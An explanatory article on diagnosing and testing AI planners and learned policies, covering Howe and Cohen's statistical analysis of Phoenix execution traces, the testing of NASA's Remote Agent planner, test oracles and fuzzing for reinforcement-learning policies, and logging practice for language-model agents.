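# Debugging AI planners from execution data when only a weak model of their behaviour is available

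## Why planners fail during development and what a weak model is

An AI planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Some planners search through sequences until they find one that works. Others adapt a stored plan or follow a policy, which is a rule (often a trained neural network) that picks the next action from the current state. The newest kind uses a language model to choose actions. Planners of every kind fail, and during development the code alone is often not enough for developers to work out why, because the fault may lie in the planner, in its environment, or in a mismatch between the two. In the early 1990s Adele Howe and Paul Cohen, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, developed a way to debug such a planner. They ran it many times and searched the records for statistical links between its actions and its later failures. They then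 used a rough understanding of the planner to help explain the links and choose repairs.

*An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning* (Weld, 1994) describes a planning algorithm as taking three inputs, each in a formal language: a description of the world, a description of the goal, and a description of the possible actions, called the domain theory. The algorithm outputs a plan, which is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal from any starting world that fits the first description. The plan is only guaranteed to work if the descriptions are accurate. If the domain theory omits the fact that a certain road floods in spring, a correct algorithm can still send a truck down that road when it is flooded.

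### Phoenix

Howe and Cohen worked on Phoenix, a planner whose descriptions were bound to have such gaps. *Trial by Fire* (Cohen, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) describes how Phoenix manages simulated forest fires in real time. The researchers also used it to study how an agent's design, behaviour and environment depend on one another. The simulation uses a map of Yellowstone National Park with roads, obstacles, elevations and ground cover. Watchtowers, fuel trucks, helicopters and bulldozers are separate agents, and another agent, the fireboss, coordinates their efforts without controlling them. To stop a fire, bulldozers surround it with fireline, a strip of ground cleared of anything that burns.

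Both the fires and the agents are unpredictable. Howe (1996), in *Identifying Contributors to Failure in Phoenix*, lists the factors that drive a fire as wind speed and direction, terrain and elevation, the type and moisture of the fuel, and boundaries such as rivers, roads and lakes. The agents add uncertainty because they fill in their plans as they go. A stored plan may call for a bulldozer to dig a stretch of line but leave the details open until it is time to dig. Agents also react to their surroundings, so a bulldozer will deal with an approaching fire first.

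A run is one execution of the planner on one task, from start to success or failure. The simplest task in Phoenix is to get a vehicle to its destination by a deadline, and Cohen, St. Amant and Hart (1992), in *Early Warnings of Plan Failure, False Positives and Envelopes*, collected 1,139 runs of it. They chose pairs of points 70 km apart in a straight line, had the planner construct a path between each pair, and checked every vehicle's progress every 1,000 simulated seconds. With a deadline of 15,000 seconds, 654 vehicles arrived in time and 485 did not. They picked that deadline because it split the runs almost evenly, so the failure rate doesn't measure how good the planner was. Even with only one vehicle and one destination, the runs varied widely. After 5,000 seconds the vehicles had on average about 54 km still to go, but the figure ranged from 13.6 to 79.1 km.

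For every plan, Phoenix constructs an "envelope", the minimum progress the plan must have made by each moment. If progress falls below this minimum, the planner modifies or replaces the plan before the deadline passes. "Failure" therefore has two meanings. A run fails if it misses its goal. Within a run, a failure is an event in which the planner detects that its current plan has broken down or probably will. The planner then takes a "recovery action" to repair the plan. A run can contain several failures and recovery actions and still reach its goal.

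Some of these detected failures are false alarms. Cohen and his co-authors used their data to test a rule that predicted failure for any vehicle with 60 km or more still to cover after 5,000 seconds. It flagged 261 of the 485 vehicles that would arrive late and 37 of the 654 that would arrive on time. A less sensitive rule would raise fewer false alarms but catch fewer of the late vehicles. Some of the plans recorded as failures in Phoenix might therefore have succeeded if the planner had left them alone.

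The record is the execution trace, the sequence of events in a run. Howe and Cohen's traces contained only failures and the recovery actions that repaired them, in alternation. Howe (1996), in *Detecting Dependencies*, gives a short example in which a failure named Insufficient Progress always comes straight after a recovery action named Substitute Projection. (Projection is forecasting, so judging by its name, this action swaps one of the plan's forecasts for another.) The repair may have caused the next failure, but a handful of events is too few to tell whether the pattern is more than coincidence. That takes a statistical test on many traces.

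### How a repair can cause a later failure

A recovery action is meant only to get a stalled plan moving again, so it can succeed and still leave the run worse off. In an invented example, a bulldozer falls behind while digging, and the planner responds by substituting a more optimistic forecast of the fire's spread, under which the bulldozer has enough time. The plan is consistent again and digging resumes, but the new forecast doesn't change how the fire spreads. An hour later the bulldozer is behind again, with less time and fewer options left.

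Howe writes that the designers could not say with certainty whether an action interferes with a later action in the same plan, whether it brings a short-term gain but a long-term loss, or whether failures come from a mismatch between the planner and its environment. To answer any of these questions by reasoning alone, a designer would have to trace one action's effects through the rest of the run. This would mean working out how the fire burns from that point on, how each agent fills in the open parts of its plan, and how each reacts to what it then meets, all of which affect one another. Howe adds that these questions are hardest to answer in large, complex systems, where harmful interactions are also most likely.

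For recovery actions, Howe and Cohen (1996), in *Detecting and Explaining Dependencies in Execution Traces*, ask whether they are "helping or hindering" the progress of plans. The question mattered because Phoenix's recovery component was new and kept changing. Howe and Cohen (1991), in *Failure Recovery*, report three experiments that measured the component's initial performance, compared two strategies for selecting a recovery method, and compared the original set of methods with a redesigned set that their model predicted would cost less on average. A redesign can lower the cost of recovery and still leave plans worse off afterwards, which a developer who measures only the cost will miss.

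In *Analyzing Failure Recovery to Improve Planner Design*, Howe (1992) traced one failure in Phoenix to a particular recovery action and modified the planner accordingly. The change removed that source of failure and reduced the overall incidence of failure. This single case shows that a planner can damage its own plans and that such a fault can be repaired. Howe also states that failures during development can often be traced to the planner's own actions. One case cannot support that broader claim, though it is what one would expect of software that is still full of bugs.

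### Weak and complete models

A weak model is partial knowledge of how a planner and its environment interact. It is enough to suggest explanations for a failure, but not enough to predict what the planner will do or to prove anything about it. A complete model would allow both. For Phoenix the difference looks roughly like this:

| | A complete model would contain | A weak model contains |
|---|---|---|
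| Fire | The exact rate and direction of spread for every combination of wind, terrain, fuel and boundary, with the probability of each change in the weather | The factors that matter, and the knowledge that a fire can outrun a forecast |
| Agents | What each agent does in every situation, including its reactions to nearby fire | The kinds of agent and the actions open to them |
| Plans | Every way of filling in a stored plan, with all the effects of each step | The stored plans, the order of their steps, and the places where one step relies on the result of another |
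| Failures and recovery | The precise conditions for each failure, and everything that each recovery action changes later in the run | The types of failure, the recovery actions available, and roughly what each action alters in a plan |

The Phoenix planner and its fire simulator were both programs that the researchers could read, so in a sense they had a complete model of Phoenix. But nobody can see how programs of that size will behave without running them. A single run shows what happens with one fire and one plan, not whether a given recovery action tends to do harm. To find that out, a designer has to run the system many times and look for regularities, as Howe and Cohen did. With a real forest, the designer would not even have code for the environment.

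The statistical search needs less than a weak model. Howe calls it "syntactic", meaning that it looks only at which events follow which, and concludes that it would work on any planner in any environment. This slightly overstates its generality, because someone still has to decide what counts as a failure and which kinds of pattern to look for. The search will never test a pattern that is not on the list, as Howe (1996) acknowledges in *Dependency Detection*. These requirements are still modest. A developer needs the knowledge in the table's right-hand column only after finding a link, to work out what in the plans could have produced it.

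In *Improving the reliability of artificial intelligence planning systems*, Howe (1995) says that the main advantage of this approach over existing ones is that it relies on "only a weak model", which makes it most suitable while a planner is being developed. The Phoenix work suggests three reasons why it suits development in particular.

A planner's code keeps changing during development, so a detailed model of last month's version may be wrong about this month's. In *Applications and Extensions of Dependency Detection* (Howe, 1996), the researchers collected traces from one version of Phoenix, again after changing the strategy for selecting recovery actions, and a third time after adding two new recovery actions. To their surprise, the statistical links found in the three versions overlapped very little. Howe treats this result as only suggestive. If it holds more widely, it favours a method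 that needs no elaborate model, because developers don't have to rebuild one after each change. But the links also go out of date, so developers must gather fresh runs for each new version.

Developers also have imperfect knowledge of the environment. They learn what matters in it partly by watching the planner fail, so a method that required a full description of it at the start would depend on information they are still trying to find.

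Finally, failures are hard to reproduce. A programmer can usually reproduce a bug in ordinary software by repeating the input, but in Phoenix the input includes a fire, the weather, and the moment when each agent fills in its plan. A simulator that starts from the same random numbers can often replay a run exactly. But once a developer alters the planner, the bulldozers arrive at slightly different times, the fire meets a different line, and the failure may vanish even though its cause is still in the code. Counting failures over many runs avoids this problem because no single run has to be repeated.

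These reasons are all temporary. As a planner stabilises and its developers understand its environment better, a fuller model becomes worth building.

### Three questions about failure

A developer can ask three questions, which are worth separating because each requires different work and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Testing means running the planner on tasks and checking the results to see whether it fails. Used as a test, the 1,139 journeys show that vehicles sometimes miss a deadline of 15,000 seconds, but not why any particular vehicle was late.

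*Why does it fail?* Diagnosis addresses this question by starting from failures that have already occurred and looking for what contributed to them. It therefore cannot help with a failure that has never appeared in a trace.

Formal verification is used to establish whether a system can ever fail. It takes a model of the system and proves mathematically that the system has a stated property, such as that no bulldozer ever drives into a fire. Even a thousand successful runs cannot prove this. The proof holds only for the system as the model describes it, so verification needs a model much closer to the middle column of the table than to the right-hand one.

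Howe's diagnostic procedure, called failure recovery analysis, has four steps: find dependencies in the execution traces (failures that follow a particular event more often than chance would explain), map them to structures in the plans, explain how those structures might produce them, and recommend changes. Only the first step rests on statistical arguments (Howe, 1996, *Explaining Dependencies*). A significant test result therefore does not support a developer's later explanation of the dependency, and that explanation needs separate evidence.

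Developers who build planners from language models are in much the same position today. They know the instructions they wrote and the tools they supplied, and they can read the record of a run. But they cannot work out from the model's billions of parameters what it will do at the fortieth step of a task, and the websites and software it acts on change without notice. Some recent planners also try to recover from failures, as Phoenix did. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) addresses robot failures caused by unexpected obstacles, sensor errors or changes in the surroundings. It combines a model that takes in images and text with a planner that reacts during execution, to check for likely failures beforehand and handle those that occur. Such a repair can set up the next failure, as Phoenix's repairs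 could, and developers are even less likely to see this in the code.

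## Testing a planner to find its failures

Howe and Cohen's method needs recorded failures, and Phoenix, which was still under development, produced many. A planner that is nearly ready for use fails less often, and if it will command a spacecraft, its developers cannot wait for it to fail in service. They have to provoke failures by choosing tasks that are likely to expose faults. They also need a test oracle, a procedure that checks whether the planner's output is right. Choosing tasks and building an oracle are both harder for planners than for most software, because a planner accepts a vast range of tasks and nobody knows the right answer to most of them beforehand.

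### The Remote Agent tests

NASA faced both difficulties with the Remote Agent, a set of programs that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment in 1999. It was the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes the testing of its planner. The planner received a set of goals, such as firing the ion engine for long periods and photographing asteroids for navigation, and built a schedule of activities to achieve them. Another program, the executive, carried out the schedule, and nobody could intervene between planning and execution.

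The planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by producing none within the time limit, which the testers called a failure to converge. It searched by making choices and backing out of those that led nowhere, so on some tasks it would always run out of time even though a plan existed. Ideally the team would have proved that the planner's domain model could only lead to plans that met the requirements. They judged this almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question of that kind. (Other researchers did apply model checking, a form of formal verification, to the executive.)

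Testing every input was also impossible. The testers described a planning task with 20 parameters, including the start time, the state of the camera, the goals, and the time the probe needed to turn. Several of these could take infinitely many values, so the testers picked between two and ten values for each, mostly by intuition about where the planner's behaviour might change. That still left about 30 billion combinations, including some that could never occur, and the testers completed about ten cases per working day.

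They therefore used all-pairs selection, which ensures that for any two parameters, every combination of their chosen values appears in at least one test case. Three on/off switches, for example, have eight possible settings, but four cover all pairs: all off, and each of the three settings with exactly two switches on. The number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred cases can cover all pairs for a system with more than eighty parameters.

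An all-pairs case differs from a normal task in many ways at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. The team therefore also built an "all-values" set. Each case changed one parameter of a baseline task for which the planner was known to produce a valid plan, so if the case failed, the changed value had to be involved. If parameter i has vᵢ values, the set needs 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases, including the baseline. When an all-pairs case failed, the analysts first assumed that it had the same fault as any failed all-values case that shared one of its values. They investigated further only if the case still failed after a programmer had fixed that fault.

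The all-pairs set had 126 cases and the all-values set had 119. Smith and colleagues report a total of 289, which includes additional cases, some of them for the planner's connections to other software.

#### The two oracles

A timer served as the oracle for convergence. Correctness was harder to check because the planner built its plans from the domain model, so comparing a plan with that model could not reveal a mistake in the model. The team wrote a small, separate set of requirements in first-order predicate logic, a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them. One requirement might be that the probe is pointing in the right direction whenever the engine fires. Spacecraft experts checked English translations of the requirements, and a program checked every plan against the logical versions.

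The same program also translated the domain model into logic and checked the plans against it. A plan that broke the model's rules pointed to a fault in the search program, while a plan that followed the model but broke a requirement pointed to a fault in the model. Neither check could catch violations of unwritten requirements.

#### What the tests found and what they cost

The bugs that the team knew of by the end fall into four groups:

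| Kind of bug | Found by all-values cases | Added by all-pairs cases | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to converge | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |

Together, the two selected sets caught 88% of the convergence and correctness bugs, but only half of the interface and engine bugs. The rest came from the interface tests or turned up by chance during development. These percentages exclude bugs that were never found. All-pairs cases helped most with convergence, probably because a search tends to get stuck when several constraints interact.

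The all-pairs set missed a bug that depended on three quantities together: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next period for taking navigation pictures, and the duration of the turn towards the first asteroid. The team found it by luck while putting the system together. All-pairs selection guarantees only that faults triggered by one or two of the chosen values will show up, so it can miss faults that need three values or that depend on values nobody chose. Smith and colleagues point out that an equation relating the three quantities would have identified the values worth testing, but a tester would need to understand the domain model well enough to write it.

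Late in the project, the team did use such knowledge. They worked out 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 cases at, near and between them. These cases uncovered two more bugs. The original tests had also concentrated on variations of two planned missions. When managers cut the main mission from six days to two at the last minute, the shorter schedule had no slack between activities, and the planner failed to converge on some tasks. The team lacked a measure of coverage, meaning how much of the planner's possible behaviour a set of tests exercises. Testers of ordinary programs can count the lines of code that their tests reach, but the team knew of no equivalent for a planner's domain model.

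A full cycle of tests took nearly six work-weeks. Running the cases took about half a day, while updating and debugging the tests took half the total time because the planner's inputs kept changing. Much of the rest went on diagnosis, since the oracles detected failures but not their causes. When the planner had found no plan, an analyst searched the record for excessive backtracking or compared it with records of similar tasks that had succeeded. This took eight to ten working days per cycle. Diagnosing incorrect plans took only two or three days, because the oracle had already identified the faulty part of the plan.

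Smith and colleagues suggested automating the diagnosis, and named Howe and Cohen's statistical analysis as work that could be applied or extended. Howe and Cohen studied what went wrong while Phoenix was carrying out its plans, whereas these analysts mostly wanted to know why a search had produced no plan, so they would have had to adapt the analysis by treating choices within the search as the events. But they were already comparing failed runs with successful ones by hand, and a statistical test makes much the same comparison using counts.

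The planner showed no faults during the flight experiment. The authors still say that they had no objective measure of how reliable it was.

### When a failure is a bug

A policy learned by a neural network has no readable domain model like the Remote Agent's, so testers depend even more on running it. A test case for a policy is a starting state, such as the position and speed of a car. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a key that fixes every random number in the simulator. (Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using rewards.) It also has the policy always take its most likely action, so that a case produces the same run each time. The oracle then reads the recorded run and returns pass or fail.

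Such an oracle can report a bug when failure was unavoidable. If a test starts a car at full speed one metre from a wall, the car will crash whatever the policy does. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer et al., 2022) therefore proposed counting a state as a bug only if another policy would do better from there. Let c(s) be the cost of the policy's plan from state s, or infinity if the policy never reaches the goal, and let c*(s) be the lowest cost of any plan from s. Then s is a bug if c(s) > c*(s). Testers who care only about reaching the goal can instead count a state as a bug if the policy fails from there and another policy would succeed.

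This definition concerns the whole run that starts from a state. For example, if two adjoining rooms each have their own exit, a policy that always walks into the other room never gets out, even though walking next door could be part of a successful plan from either room. Finding which decision caused a run to fail is a separate problem.

The definition matters more for some tasks than for others. Steinmetz and colleagues tested policies on standard planning problems, and for some of these they could determine exactly which states had a solution. In problems where actions can always be undone, every state has a solution, so every failure was a bug. Floortile and Matching Blocksworld contain dead ends, which are states from which no plan reaches the goal. Only 4.6% of the test states that the policy failed to solve in Floortile were bugs, and 1.1% in Matching Blocksworld. The rest had no solution.

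### Oracles for learned policies

Deciding whether a state is a bug can be as hard as finding the best plan, and developers often train a policy because finding that plan takes too long. Practical oracles therefore confirm some bugs and leave other states undecided.

The obvious approach is to search for a better plan. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that estimates of the lowest possible cost cannot replace one. If a policy's plan costs 20 and a calculation shows that no plan can cost less than 12, the best plan may still cost 20. Only a plan that costs less than 20 shows that the policy could have done better. One of their oracles passes the policy's plan to a program that tries to shorten it. Another tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue from the resulting state. If the policy fails from the original state but succeeds after one of these sequences, the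 original state is a bug. In a transport problem, this oracle confirmed 97.8% of the failures that a perfect oracle would have confirmed, but only 19.8% in a problem called VisitAll.

#### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing avoids the search by comparing two runs of the same policy. A tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either task, only how the two answers should be related. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applied this to policies in video games, removing or shifting obstacles to create pairs of states in which one was certainly easier than the other. If the policy does worse from the easier state, that state is a bug.

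In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues replaced the hand-made pairs with a calculation. From the formal description of a planning problem, their program computes a number D(s, t) for two states s and t. The lowest-cost plan from t costs at least D less than the lowest-cost plan from s. Suppose D is 3 and the policy reaches the goal from s at a cost of 10. Some plan from t must then cost 7 or less, so if the policy's cost from t is 9, t is a bug. D can also be negative. If avoiding an obstacle adds at most 2 to the lowest cost, D is −2, and the state with the obstacle is a bug if the obstacle raises the policy's cost by more than 2.

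These oracles found bugs much faster than search did, and combining the two kinds worked even better in almost every comparison. But the calculation requires an accurate formal description of every action, which a developer with only a weak model does not have.

*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of agents that move around simulated homes. The tests check only rules that hold for any efficient route. For example, neither adding a detour nor changing the colour of the furniture should shorten the journey. In one case, an agent took 367 steps to reach a toilet, but only 113 when the testers gave it an intermediate goal on the way. On average, the agents broke one of the rules in 31.9% of tests.

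The shorter run proves that a better route existed, but not that the agent could have known about it. An agent that sees a house only through its own cameras has to explore, so part of the difference may be luck in which door it tried first. Passing the test is also weak evidence of good planning, because an agent that takes an equally poor route both times will pass.

#### Comparison with another agent

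Differential testing gives the same task to two or more systems and looks for differences. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy with other versions produced during its training. A state is a bug if any of those versions does better from it. The method can also switch between versions mid-run, so a version that never reaches the goal can still contribute a better part of a plan. These oracles were competitive with the best existing ones when used alone, and adding them to other oracles gave the best results.

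In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead compare the agent being tested with a second agent, the challenger. They first test the original agent for crashes and other serious failures and keep the records of all its runs, good and bad. They train the challenger on those records alone, then look for starting states from which it earns more reward than the original. The original agents succeeded in 93% to 99% of ordinary runs, yet the researchers found an average of 2,518 such cases per environment across five environments. They included any improvement in reward, however small, so some of these cases are too minor to be worth fixing.

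For a test oracle, it seems to matter more that a challenger behaves differently from the original agent than that it performs better overall. In a task where a weak car must climb a hill, one training method produced challengers with slightly higher average rewards, but challengers from another method exposed faults in 3,752 cases, compared with 2,144 for the first.

### Agent errors and unsolvable tasks

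When a robot fails to deliver a package, its policy may be poor, or a pallet may be blocking every route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool for distinguishing these two causes. AIProbe generates varied environments and tasks, then gives each task to a search program that can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model of the world. If the search finds a safe plan and the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent. If the search establishes that no plan exists, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

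In a grid world called Lava, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Of 10,000 generated tasks, about 6,815 were impossible, and the original agent solved all the others. A tester who saw only that the agent failed two tasks out of three might have retrained it, although it could not have solved any more of them. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's model, it failed about 2,138 of the solvable tasks, so the method does detect a real fault when there is one.

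The results for an aircraft collision-avoidance system are harder to interpret. The original agent made about 263 errors on solvable tasks, while deliberately damaged versions made between 96 and 125. The damaged versions flew faster and so avoided some collisions. A model that fails fewer tests is therefore not necessarily sounder.

The reliability of AIProbe's verdicts depends on its search. In Lava, a simple exhaustive search divided the tasks into possible and impossible exactly as AIProbe did. In the game Flappy Bird, AIProbe ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks and could not assign blame. In a comparison that allowed half an hour per task, its search classed 817 Flappy Bird tasks as impossible, but the exhaustive search confirmed only 20. AIProbe also cannot assign blame where the same actions may lead to different results, as they did in a simulation of a walking robot.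 The unpredictable fires in Phoenix would have caused the same problem.

### Fuzzing

Before applying the oracles above, a tester has to choose which states to test. Testers of learned policies often do this by fuzzing, which means generating inputs at random, altering them slightly, and keeping the promising ones for further alteration. In *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues steer fuzzing towards states where the policy's route seems to double back or take a detour. This exposed more bugs in many of their tests.

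Steering does not always help. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer from 2022, keeps an altered starting state if the policy earns less reward from it or if the resulting run is unlike earlier ones. Its developers reported that the second rule, a form of coverage, helped it find more faults. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented the program from its published description and compared it with a version without the coverage rule and with purely random testing, on seven tasks with 5,000 tests each.

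Both fuzzers found more faults than random testing on six of the seven tasks. The plain version always did at least as well as the one with the coverage rule, finding 175% more faults in the aircraft task and 33% more in CARLA, a driving simulator. Calculating coverage also more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA. On the seventh task, landing a spacecraft, neither fuzzer beat random testing. The policy failed from only about 0.5% of starting states in that task, and these were clustered, which should have favoured a guided search. How novel a run looks is evidently a poor guide to which differences matter to the planner.

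The study also found errors in the original test code. In a task where several agents have to coordinate, the program was meant to store starting states for reuse, but it stored references to them rather than copies. Running a simulation therefore changed the stored states, so later tests began with agents that had already failed or finished.

### From failed cases to bugs

Faults in the testing equipment also affected tests of the Remote Agent. The planner's input formats changed with almost every release, sometimes without notice. Test cases then gave the planner unintended inputs, so some failed when they should have passed, and vice versa. A failed case can come from a fault in the test, an impossible task, or a fault in the planner.

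Even after a tester has removed the first two kinds, the number of failed cases is a poor guide to the number of faults. Smith and colleagues note that fifty failed cases could come from fifty underlying bugs or just one, so their analysts grouped failures with similar apparent causes into a single report. For the hill-climbing car, He and colleagues divided the possible starting states into small regions and found that their 3,752 cases fell into only about 58 of them. The number of faults could still be higher or lower than 58, because one mistake in a policy can affect several regions and one region can contain several mistakes.

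Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testers should look for different kinds of fault instead of collecting as many failures as possible. But repeated failures have some uses. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, used bug states as extra starting points for training in six simple games, and often reduced the number of bugs while keeping rewards similar. This can work even if nobody knows what the bugs have in common. Having many failures of the same kind also helps in a statistical search for causes.

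Passing a test suite shows that this version of the planner behaved acceptably on those inputs, by the oracle's standard. Extending that conclusion to other inputs requires a reason to think they are similar to the tested ones, which a coverage measure would provide. The proportion of tests that fail is also not the planner's failure rate in use, because testers choose boundary values and fuzzers search for inputs that cause failures. Estimating that rate requires tasks drawn at random from those the planner will face in use.

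The same selection can mislead a developer looking for the causes of failures. If a fuzzer keeps returning to states where a robot is near a wall, actions common near walls will appear in many failed runs, whether or not they contributed to the failures. To allow for this, the developer has to know how each test case entered the suite as well as what happened when the planner ran it.

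## Recording runs so that they can be compared

A raw log contains whatever the program happened to output, so to compare runs statistically, a developer has to describe them all with the same small set of events and then count how often one event follows another. The developer must decide which actions count as the same, what counts as a failure, and which runs to include in the comparison. A poor decision about any of these can hide a real link between events or suggest a false one.

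### Choosing the event types

Phoenix's traces recorded only failures and recovery actions. This suited Howe and Cohen's question about repairs, but limited what they could find. If an ordinary action such as digging caused a plan's first failure, the trace did not include that action.

It is harder to decide how finely to divide the events. Take this trace from an invented fire-fighting planner, in which "swap forecast" and "change route" are repairs and the other events are failures:

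*behind schedule → swap forecast → behind schedule → change route → low fuel → swap forecast → behind schedule → change route → fire too close*

The planner falls behind schedule straight after both forecast swaps, but after neither change of route. If the developer had logged both repairs as "change plan", the trace would show four plan changes, two of them just before "behind schedule", and the difference between the repairs would be lost. If the developer had instead included the bulldozer, the location and the wind in the name of each repair, all four might be different events that occur once each. Over many runs, the counts might look like this:

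| Event type | Times it occurred | Times "behind schedule" came next |
|---|---|---|
| Change plan (too coarse) | 40 | 20 |
| Swap forecast | 20 | 16 |
| Change route | 20 | 4 |
| Swap forecast, bulldozer 2, north line, strong wind (too fine) | 1 | 1 |

If "behind schedule" also immediately follows half of the planner's other repairs, "change plan" looks harmless. The 100% failure rate in the last row comes from a single case, so it is very little evidence.

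Counts become low even with a small vocabulary. *Finding Dependencies in Phoenix Data* (Howe, 1996) describes a set of traces with 946 events, in which only eight types of failure occurred at least five times. Howe searched these traces for sequences of three events that led to a failure, with 18 possible values for each event. That allows 18³ = 5,832 sequences, about six times the number of events.

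It is safest to log events in detail and group them into types afterwards, because a developer can always merge two types but cannot split one if the details were not recorded. The developer should settle the grouping before looking at which runs failed. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep regrouping until a link between some event type and failure appears by chance.

### Labelling failures and outcomes

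Developers of a new planner may not know what types of failure to expect, but records from similar deployed systems can suggest some. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) drew up a classification from reports covering about 5,400 hours of operation by Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that explores the deep sea. For each dive, the operators write a paragraph on its goals, how the vehicle behaved, and why the dive ended.

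On dive 510, a methane sensor attached to the vehicle's recovery hook caused uneven drag, which made Sentry hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. It surveyed every planned altitude, but its track wandered. The classification has three dimensions, and the last column of this table applies them to that dive:

| Dimension | Classes | Dive 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Hardware, software, environment or human error | Hardware |
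| Condition | Constant or intermittent; before, during or after some state; caused by that state or only correlated with it | During travel above 0.6 m/s |
| Effect | Ends the mission, makes behaviour deviate from the plan, or degrades the system without changing its behaviour yet | Deviation |

The cause is open to dispute, because somebody chose to attach the sensor to the hook and "human error" would also be a reasonable label. The condition is more useful for a statistical search, because a program can look for the same state in other dives. But Thierauf and Scheutz warn that conditions and causal relationships are hard to judge from written records alone. For example, if a sensor always fails in mid-dive, the failures will correlate with depth, but the cause may be a setting that switches the sensor off after a certain time.

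Of the 445 dives reviewed, 253 had no problems, 168 deviated from the plan but completed the mission, and 24 ended early. The failure rate is 5.4% if only dives that ended early count as failures, and 43.1% if every deviation counts. A developer who keeps all three labels can use either definition later. The paper also concludes that no single type of cause accounts for most failures, but its results table gives counts only for outcomes, so a reader cannot check this.

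Outcomes are harder to label for agents built from language models, because a failed run often looks normal. In the tests in *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures produced no error signal, only a plausible answer that was unusable. A program that labelled runs by searching for error messages would have counted these as successes. Checking the final answer is better but can still miss many failures. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) analyses 216 runs that failed a test with requirements for both the answer and the way the agent reached it. Only 93 of them had a fault in the final answer, and the answer was enough for a complete diagnosis in only 14.

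### How long to wait for a failure

The original version of Howe and Cohen's method linked a recovery action only to the next failure. *Improving the Matching* (Howe, 1996) describes a later version that allows unrelated events in between. It looks for the precursor and the failure within a "window" of consecutive events. For a precursor of P events, the default window has 2P + 1 places: P for the precursor, P for unrelated events, and one for the failure. A two-event precursor gets a window of five. The precursor's events must occur in the right order, but they don't have to be adjacent.

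Some effects take much longer to appear. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a language-model agent whose wrong decision at step 7 only becomes visible at step 50. A five-event window would miss this, but a very long window also catches failures unrelated to the action. If every event has a 10% chance of being a failure, whatever came before it, 41% of five-event windows and 99.5% of fifty-event windows contain at least one failure, so harmful and harmless actions would look almost the same with the longer window.

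Knowing how the planner works can help the developer decide where the window should end. A swapped forecast in the invented planner can mislead it directly only while that forecast is in use, so the window could close when the planner makes a new forecast. The developer also has to handle windows that extend past the end of the log. If a run finished successfully two events after an action, no failure followed, but if the log broke off at that point, the outcome is unknown, and counting it as a success would make the action look safer than it is.

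### Which runs to repeat and keep

Strong wind might make the invented planner swap forecasts more often and also make it fall behind. The swaps would then appear to cause delays even if they did no harm. To reduce this problem, a developer can run each task several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a simulation, and compare runs that faced the same fire and terrain. If the wind varies between those runs, the log has to include it. The log should also identify the version of the planner, since the links in Phoenix changed after small modifications.

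Fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce a run of a language-model agent, because the model's answers can vary and the websites the agent uses can change. Huo and colleagues note that developers may then be unable to tell whether a failure came from a defect, chance variation in the model's output, or the environment. They recommend controlling or replaying these sources of variation, or at least logging them.

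Developers also have to keep the successful runs. If a planner always starts by loading a map, "load map" will appear in every failed run, and developers can't tell that it also appears in every successful run unless they have kept those runs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 380 runs of three agent systems, of which 220 failed and 160 did not.

Successes are easy to miss in traces like Phoenix's. A run without failures needs no repairs, so its trace is empty. When a repair solves a problem for good, it is the last event in the trace, and a program that counts only pairs of events will skip it. Adding a "run completed" event to the end of every trace fixes both problems.

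Logging can affect a run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that writing each record before continuing slows the system down, while writing records in the background can put them in the wrong order or lose the last few in a crash. The lost records cover the events just before the failure, which are often the ones a developer most needs. The log should therefore mark any gap, and the logging method should stay the same across all runs being compared.

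### Turning free text into events

Phoenix's programmers had already named its failures and recovery actions. The logs of language-model agents have some fixed fields, such as the time and the tool's name, but *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that users' questions, retrieved documents and the model's own messages are mostly unstructured text. The same search may be worded differently in every run.

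In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a language model to convert such logs into events. Their tool, Famas, reruns the failed task 20 times. It splits each log into chunks, because language models extract information less reliably from long texts. The model then converts each record into a triple of agent, action and resulting state, such as "web agent, search, page of results". Famas groups the triples by agent, and the model clusters those with the same meaning. Triples in the same cluster count as the same event, even if the logs worded them differently.

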